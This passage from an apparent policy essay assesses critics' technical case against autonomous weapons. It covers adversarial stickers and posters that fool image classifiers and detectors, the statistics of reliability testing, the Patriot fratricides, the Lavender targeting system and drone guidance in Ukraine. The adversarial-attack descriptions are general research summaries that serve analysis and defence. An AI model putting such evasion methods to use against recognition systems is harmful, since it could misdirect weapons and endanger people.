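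War would produce much larger shifts than that. Snow might cover a landscape the developers photographed in summer, or soldiers might weld improvised cages onto their tanks. In a May 2025 statement, ICRAC questioned whether predictions from historical data are reliable when events in a conflict are still unfolding. Recht's experiment supports that worry, although the classifiers it tested are now several generations old and were built to recognize everyday objects.

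An adversarial example is a deliberate shift in the input. In an early physical demonstration in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. A driver would still have recognised the stop sign. However, the researchers knew the classifier's inner workings, and it only had to label a sign, not find one in a street.

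The same group then tested detectors, which, unlike classifiers, must find the object in the image. Outdoors, a widely used detector missed a stop sign covered by a doctored poster in 72.5 per cent of frames. A different detector, which the group had not designed the poster to fool, missed the sign in 40.2 per cent. An enemy who has never seen a weapon's software might therefore still be able to fool it, though less often.

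Developers can partly defend a system against doctored images by adding such images to its training data. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used this approach on a standard set of tiny photographs showing ten kinds of thing. They reached about 74 per cent accuracy under a strong attack, where an undefended network gets almost everything wrong. That is progress, but one error in four on such a limited test is still far from what a weapon would need.

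All of this supports ICRAC's claim that an enemy can make a machine err, but it is less clear how much it tells us about civilian harm. Most of these tricks make an object vanish or look harmless, and an army that hides its tanks this way thwarts the attacker without endangering anyone nearby. In 2014 Sharkey predicted a worse outcome, that enemies would learn to "game" autonomous weapons into striking unintended targets. Stickers that make a machine mistake one sign for another show that such redirection is possible in principle. Armies have always fooled each other's soldiers with decoys, but a decoy that would fool only a machine is new. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that machines make mistakes a human never would because they have no understanding of meaning or context.

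### How many trials are enough?

ICRAC's claim about testing is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose that a buyer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.999^n. The buyer needs enough trials to push that chance below 5 per cent:

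0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to roughly 4,700. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Developers can run 3,000 trials of software on recorded images in an afternoon, but that many trials with live missiles would be infeasible. They therefore rely on recordings and simulation, and the results are only as good as the simulation's resemblance to the battlefield.

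The requirement that trials be independent causes more difficulty than the number required. Flying past the same tank 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. In the results from Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It did so 92.4 per cent of the time because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Testing it repeatedly on the questions it could already answer would have produced an excellent record without revealing those failures.

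The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. A buyer who wants the same assurance separately for day and night, in four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain, has 40 combinations to test and needs 120,000 clean trials. Nobody can list every combination that a war will produce, which is why Sharkey called testing for unanticipated circumstances "not viable".

An adaptive enemy also undermines the calculation. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applies when situations arise by chance, but an opponent who discovers the one that causes failure can recreate it repeatedly. According to the ICRC, reliability and predictability depend on the environment and the task as well as the design, and the enemy controls part of the environment.

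Updates raise a similar problem. Strictly, 3,000 trials of last month's software cannot show for certain how this month's will behave, and ICRAC is right that each substantial change calls for more checking. But updates can also improve a system, and an army that refused them to preserve its test results would miss those improvements. On Kelly's consistency measure, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2.

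ICRAC goes too far when it says that the tools for verifying and validating AI systems do not yet exist. Statistical testing works even on a system that nobody understands, provided that the trials resemble its use. But nobody has a method to guarantee how a system will behave outside the conditions of its trials. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably and harmfully in the real world.

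### Restricting the weapon, and Directive 3000.09

The natural reply is to restrict a weapon's use until testing can cover the conditions it will face. A weapon that may attack only warships, inside a marked stretch of open sea, for two hours, will face far fewer unexpected situations than one that attacks vehicles across a province. The ICRC accepts that limits on task, place and time make the consequences more predictable, but doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". Wood is much more favorable to these weapons, but he too would judge them mission by mission. On testing, then, the two sides differ mostly over how many missions will qualify.

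Armies can also hire opposing teams to attack a system before the enemy does. This deals with known tricks and some new ones, but a team that finds no weakness may have been less inventive than the enemy. Armies can also monitor weapons in use and withdraw those that misbehave. The ICRC says that for this to work during an attack, an operator needs to understand the situation, have time to step in, and have a working link or control. Jamming may cut the link. After an attack, somebody has to find out what the weapon hit, which is hard behind enemy lines.

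United States policy already contains most of this reply. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing to show that they work as intended against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures. They must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or request further instructions. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. Senior officials review most new types before development and again before fielding, with exemptions that include supervised defences for ships and bases.

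Several of these provisions address ICRAC's complaints almost point by point, including the one about updates. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. It requires officials to satisfy themselves that a weapon will cope with an adaptive enemy, but lets them decide what evidence would show this.

### Hallucination, and what developers say

In its 2025 statement, ICRAC called hallucination "guaranteed" in generative models and added that users can manage such errors but never eliminate them.

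Research published that September by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues supports about half of this. They showed that a model trained to imitate text will make some errors for statistical reasons, for instance about facts that appear only once in its training data. But they blamed the problem's persistence largely on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up rewarding models for guessing. A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would be less useful, but it would not hallucinate, so the architecture does not make hallucination inevitable.

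Models in late 2026 still seldom decline to answer. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, they avoided a definite answer in only 4 per cent of the runs they got wrong. In 8 per cent they accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. An intelligence assistant that did the same might report the usual convoy on a road where the pictures show something else. So "guaranteed" is too strong, but the practical warning holds for current models.

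ICRAC also urged delegates to listen when the makers of the technology raise alarms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised one in February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which it could use the company's models. He wrote that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and refused to supply them for that purpose. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. His statement is useful support for ICRAC's view of present models, since he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But it does not support a permanent ban, and it has little bearing on a munition like the Harpy, which finds radars without a frontier model.

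## The record of systems in use

ICRAC's boldest technical claim, made in its 2015 leaflet, is that the outcome is "scientifically impossible to predict" when hostile devices running unknown software meet. The Scientists' Call, released by ICRAC in 2013, had said only that such meetings "could create unstable and unpredictable behavior". There is almost no public evidence about autonomous weapons fighting each other, so ICRAC's members have looked to programs that interacted in a market.

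### Two booksellers

In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for more than $1.7 million each. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why by watching the page, and explained it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order.

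Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by the same factor:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

That is a rise of about 27 per cent a round, and ten rounds multiply the price by 1.2684^10, or about 10.8. Bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million on the day Eisen learned of it and peaked at $23,698,655.93, which matches ten rounds of growth. Then somebody noticed, and profnath's price fell to $106.23.

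Neither rule looks dangerous alone, but together they made prices grow exponentially because the two factors multiply to more than 1. If bordeebook had asked for 0.1 per cent more than its rival instead of 27 per cent more, both prices would have fallen slowly.

Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this with simple arithmetic. Eisen did so without seeing either program, by inferring the rules from the prices. The case therefore shows that an owner who knows only its own software can be badly surprised, but not that the outcome was unpredictable.

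Combat software would be much harder for outsiders to work out, because it responds to noisy sensors and its owners try to hide how it behaves. Armed forces already reserve some radar modes for wartime so that nobody can study them beforehand. Eisen's post also suggests a reason for this secrecy. Once he and his friends could predict the prices, they started thinking about ways to exploit them.

Commanders therefore do not know the enemy's software, but they have never known what the opposing officer will do either. The law requires them to limit the effects of their attacks, which they can sometimes do without predicting how the fight will go. Either bookseller could have stopped the spiral by capping its price at $200, even if it knew nothing about the other. Similarly, a gun that carries 300 rounds and may fire only into a marked area for ten minutes can do only a limited amount of damage,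 whatever it encounters.

Such limits help less with another danger in the leaflet, that one state's fast defences might react to another's and start a war before people could step in. A single missile fired at a warship by mistake would be within any sensible limit on ammunition but might still start a war.

### The flash crash and the missing referee

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as fast, according to the regulators' report excerpted by TraderPlanet. A fund was using a program to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index. The program based its selling rate on the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume,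 so the fund's program sold faster.

Misunderstood Finance's *SEC, CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprinted the regulators' conclusion that interaction between such programs "can quickly erode liquidity". Traders are then left with no one to buy from or sell to.

At 2:45:28 an equally simple program at the futures exchange ended the worst of the crash by pausing E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised, although the fund's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51. After the close, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

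Both market cases appear in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, is also a member of ICRAC. Altmann and Sauer argue that a fail-safe worked on the stock exchange because an authority could enforce shared rules on all the traders, whereas states at war have no such authority over them. During the Cold War, sunlight on clouds and training tapes fed in by accident triggered false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had at least ten minutes or so to check and did not retaliate. Altmann and Sauer contrast this with two swarms of armed drones facing each other in a crisis, which might have a split second to determine whether a glint was a rocket.

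An army can build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, and the exchange's five-second pause suggests that the breaker can work without a human decision. But that pause applied to every trader at once. An army that halts its defences for five seconds while the enemy's weapons keep firing may lose them. Rivals could agree on limits in advance. Altmann and Sauer consider a deal among the leading powers to keep their swarms apart, but they doubt that any state able to build such weapons would accept the loss of capability.

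They also accept that the danger does not arise when only one side has autonomous weapons. Their argument therefore concerns wars between well-equipped states, which is where Arkin expected robots to be most usable.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In one of the best-documented failures of an automated weapon, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot classifies approaching objects by radar, and enemy software played no part in the failure.

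A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error partly to very broad classification criteria, which covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

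The battery then queried the aircraft's identification transponder, which should have automatically identified the aircraft as friendly, but got no reply. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace.

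The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, within their rules of engagement. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) examined both cases for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units in the campaign were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The other nine were against missiles.

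The system looks far better when its errors are measured against all coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights, so the Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. Both figures are right, because real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate meant a large share of the shots were mistakes, as with the drone over a town of 1,000 people. The board also judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable one.

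The inquiries emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), while the RAF's board listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning the Patriot. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and crew training had not covered it. ICRAC's claim that testing cannot cover the conditions of war doesn't explain this failure very well, because testing had found the weakness and the Army had not dealt with it.

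The case is also a problem for the view that a person's approval is enough. The operators who shot down the Tornado had the final say, but they had learned to trust the system "without question". Hawley called this automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but that would help only if they also had the time and information to question what the screen showed. The Patriot is a supervised defence against missiles, close to the type of weapon that Sharkey said in 2014 might be tolerable.

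Even here the record is incomplete. The board's full report is classified. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee records that the Tornado inquiry was delayed by twelve months, partly because investigators had trouble getting usable technical data from the United States. A similar mistake would probably have been documented less fully if it had killed strangers instead of an ally's aircrew.

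### Lavender and the Gaza target lists

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. ICRAC (2025) cites the Gaza operations as evidence of a shift from recognising threats by people's visible actions to "discovering" them through mass surveillance and statistics.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains that such a program gives each resident a score for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and that officers choose the score above which they may treat someone as a target. In a 2023 presentation, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool of this type that learns from data on people the military already suspects and then looks for others who resemble them. A book by the unit's head suggests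 that resemblance might include belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though wartime bombing makes many civilians change both.

Abraham's sources said the army knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's markings were errors. According to Ynetnews, that figure came from the intelligence unit's own check of a random sample, after which the army approved extensive use of the system. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one source as saying he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, a rate of 180 an hour, mostly to check that it was a man.

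A 10 per cent error rate means that the unit itself judged one in ten of the people marked not to be a militant. Abraham reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, so up to 3,700 would have been marked by mistake. The rate doesn't measure how many of those people the army attacked, and it would change whenever officers moved the threshold. It also depends on the unit's definition of a militant, and ICRAC's main complaint is that this definition is vague.

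Some errors came from the phone data rather than the algorithm. One of Abraham's sources said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a suspect had passed on to someone else. Human Rights Watch found a similar weakness in a separate tool that tracked more than a million phones to estimate how fully civilians had evacuated each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Israel had cut the power lines, and in the tool's data a resident whose phone has a flat battery looks much like one who has left, so a commander could conclude that a street full of people was empty.

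The Israeli military disputes much of this. The IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It gave no error rate. The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, although Human Rights Watch could say only that it believed the tool described there was Lavender or shared its technology. Some of the conflict may be between rules and practice, since officers can be required to check targets independently and still spend only 20 seconds on each check.

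Outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy. If that is right, the error rate was partly the military's choice, because the same software with a stricter threshold and slower review would have produced fewer wrong names.

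Lavender is a decision-support system. People set its threshold, approved the names and dropped the bombs, so the case provides little evidence about whether a machine can recognise a lawful target at the moment of attack. But the errors in its list would carry over to an autonomous drone given the same names, without even the 20 seconds of human review.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software now steers small explosive drones in the last part of many attacks. A pilot flies the drone by its video feed, but jamming or flying close to the ground can cut the signal. With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

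Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that this raises the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. A unit that had needed eight or nine drones for one target might then need only one or two. The lower range is plausible, because Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI had reported a month earlier that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. But these are field estimates, not results from controlled trials, and the companies that sell the guidance modules have a commercial interest in high numbers.

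The improvement answers part of ICRAC's case. The 2015 leaflet listed jamming as one reason autonomous weapons are insecure, but here autonomy gets the drone through the jamming. However, the hit rate measures only how well software follows an object that a person has already chosen. Both armies put out wooden and inflatable decoys, and if a pilot mistakes one for a real target, the software will still guide the drone into it accurately. Neither army publishes how often its guided drones lose the marked vehicle and hit something else.

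A Russian drone, the V2U, may go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the drone can search for and select targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon system in the full sense. The agency is not a neutral source, since it works for the side under attack. The computer it found in the wreckage shows what software the drone could run but doesn't show how often the drone picks the wrong target.

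Both sides now also avoid jamming by flying drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jammers cannot block them. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but its use weakens the argument that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomy.

### Driverless cars

Testing Arkin's standard, that a machine should do better than the people it replaces, requires a large count of errors by both machines and people. Driverless cars come closest to providing one. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, Google's sister company, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

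The company did the analysis itself. The mileage is large enough to measure the rate of injuries but not of deaths, which are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers do.

In the same month, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. The company said nobody was hurt. A fleet can evidently be much safer than people on average and still misread a scene that few human drivers would, and because its cars share software, several can misread it at once.

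Arkin finds the 82 per cent figure encouraging because it shows that a machine can beat people at a task that once seemed to need common sense. ICRAC's 2017 memorandum had allowed for this, because roads are fairly orderly. Other drivers want to avoid a collision, and road crews put out cones for drivers to see, whereas an enemy would move the cones. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that a single traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a driverless car, which the developers had apparently not planned for.

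Those cars at least failed safely, by stopping. A weapon that held fire whenever it was confused would be similarly safe for civilians, but the enemy would constantly try to confuse it, and its owners would be tempted to make it fire more readily. Waymo could also take its whole fleet off the freeways while it looked for the fault, but an army under attack may be unable to withdraw its air defences.

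Errors are also harder to count in war. A car crash leaves a wreck, usually a witness and often an insurance claim. When a drone kills a farmer its software misidentified as a soldier, the army that sent it may record a dead soldier, which makes the weapon appear more accurate.
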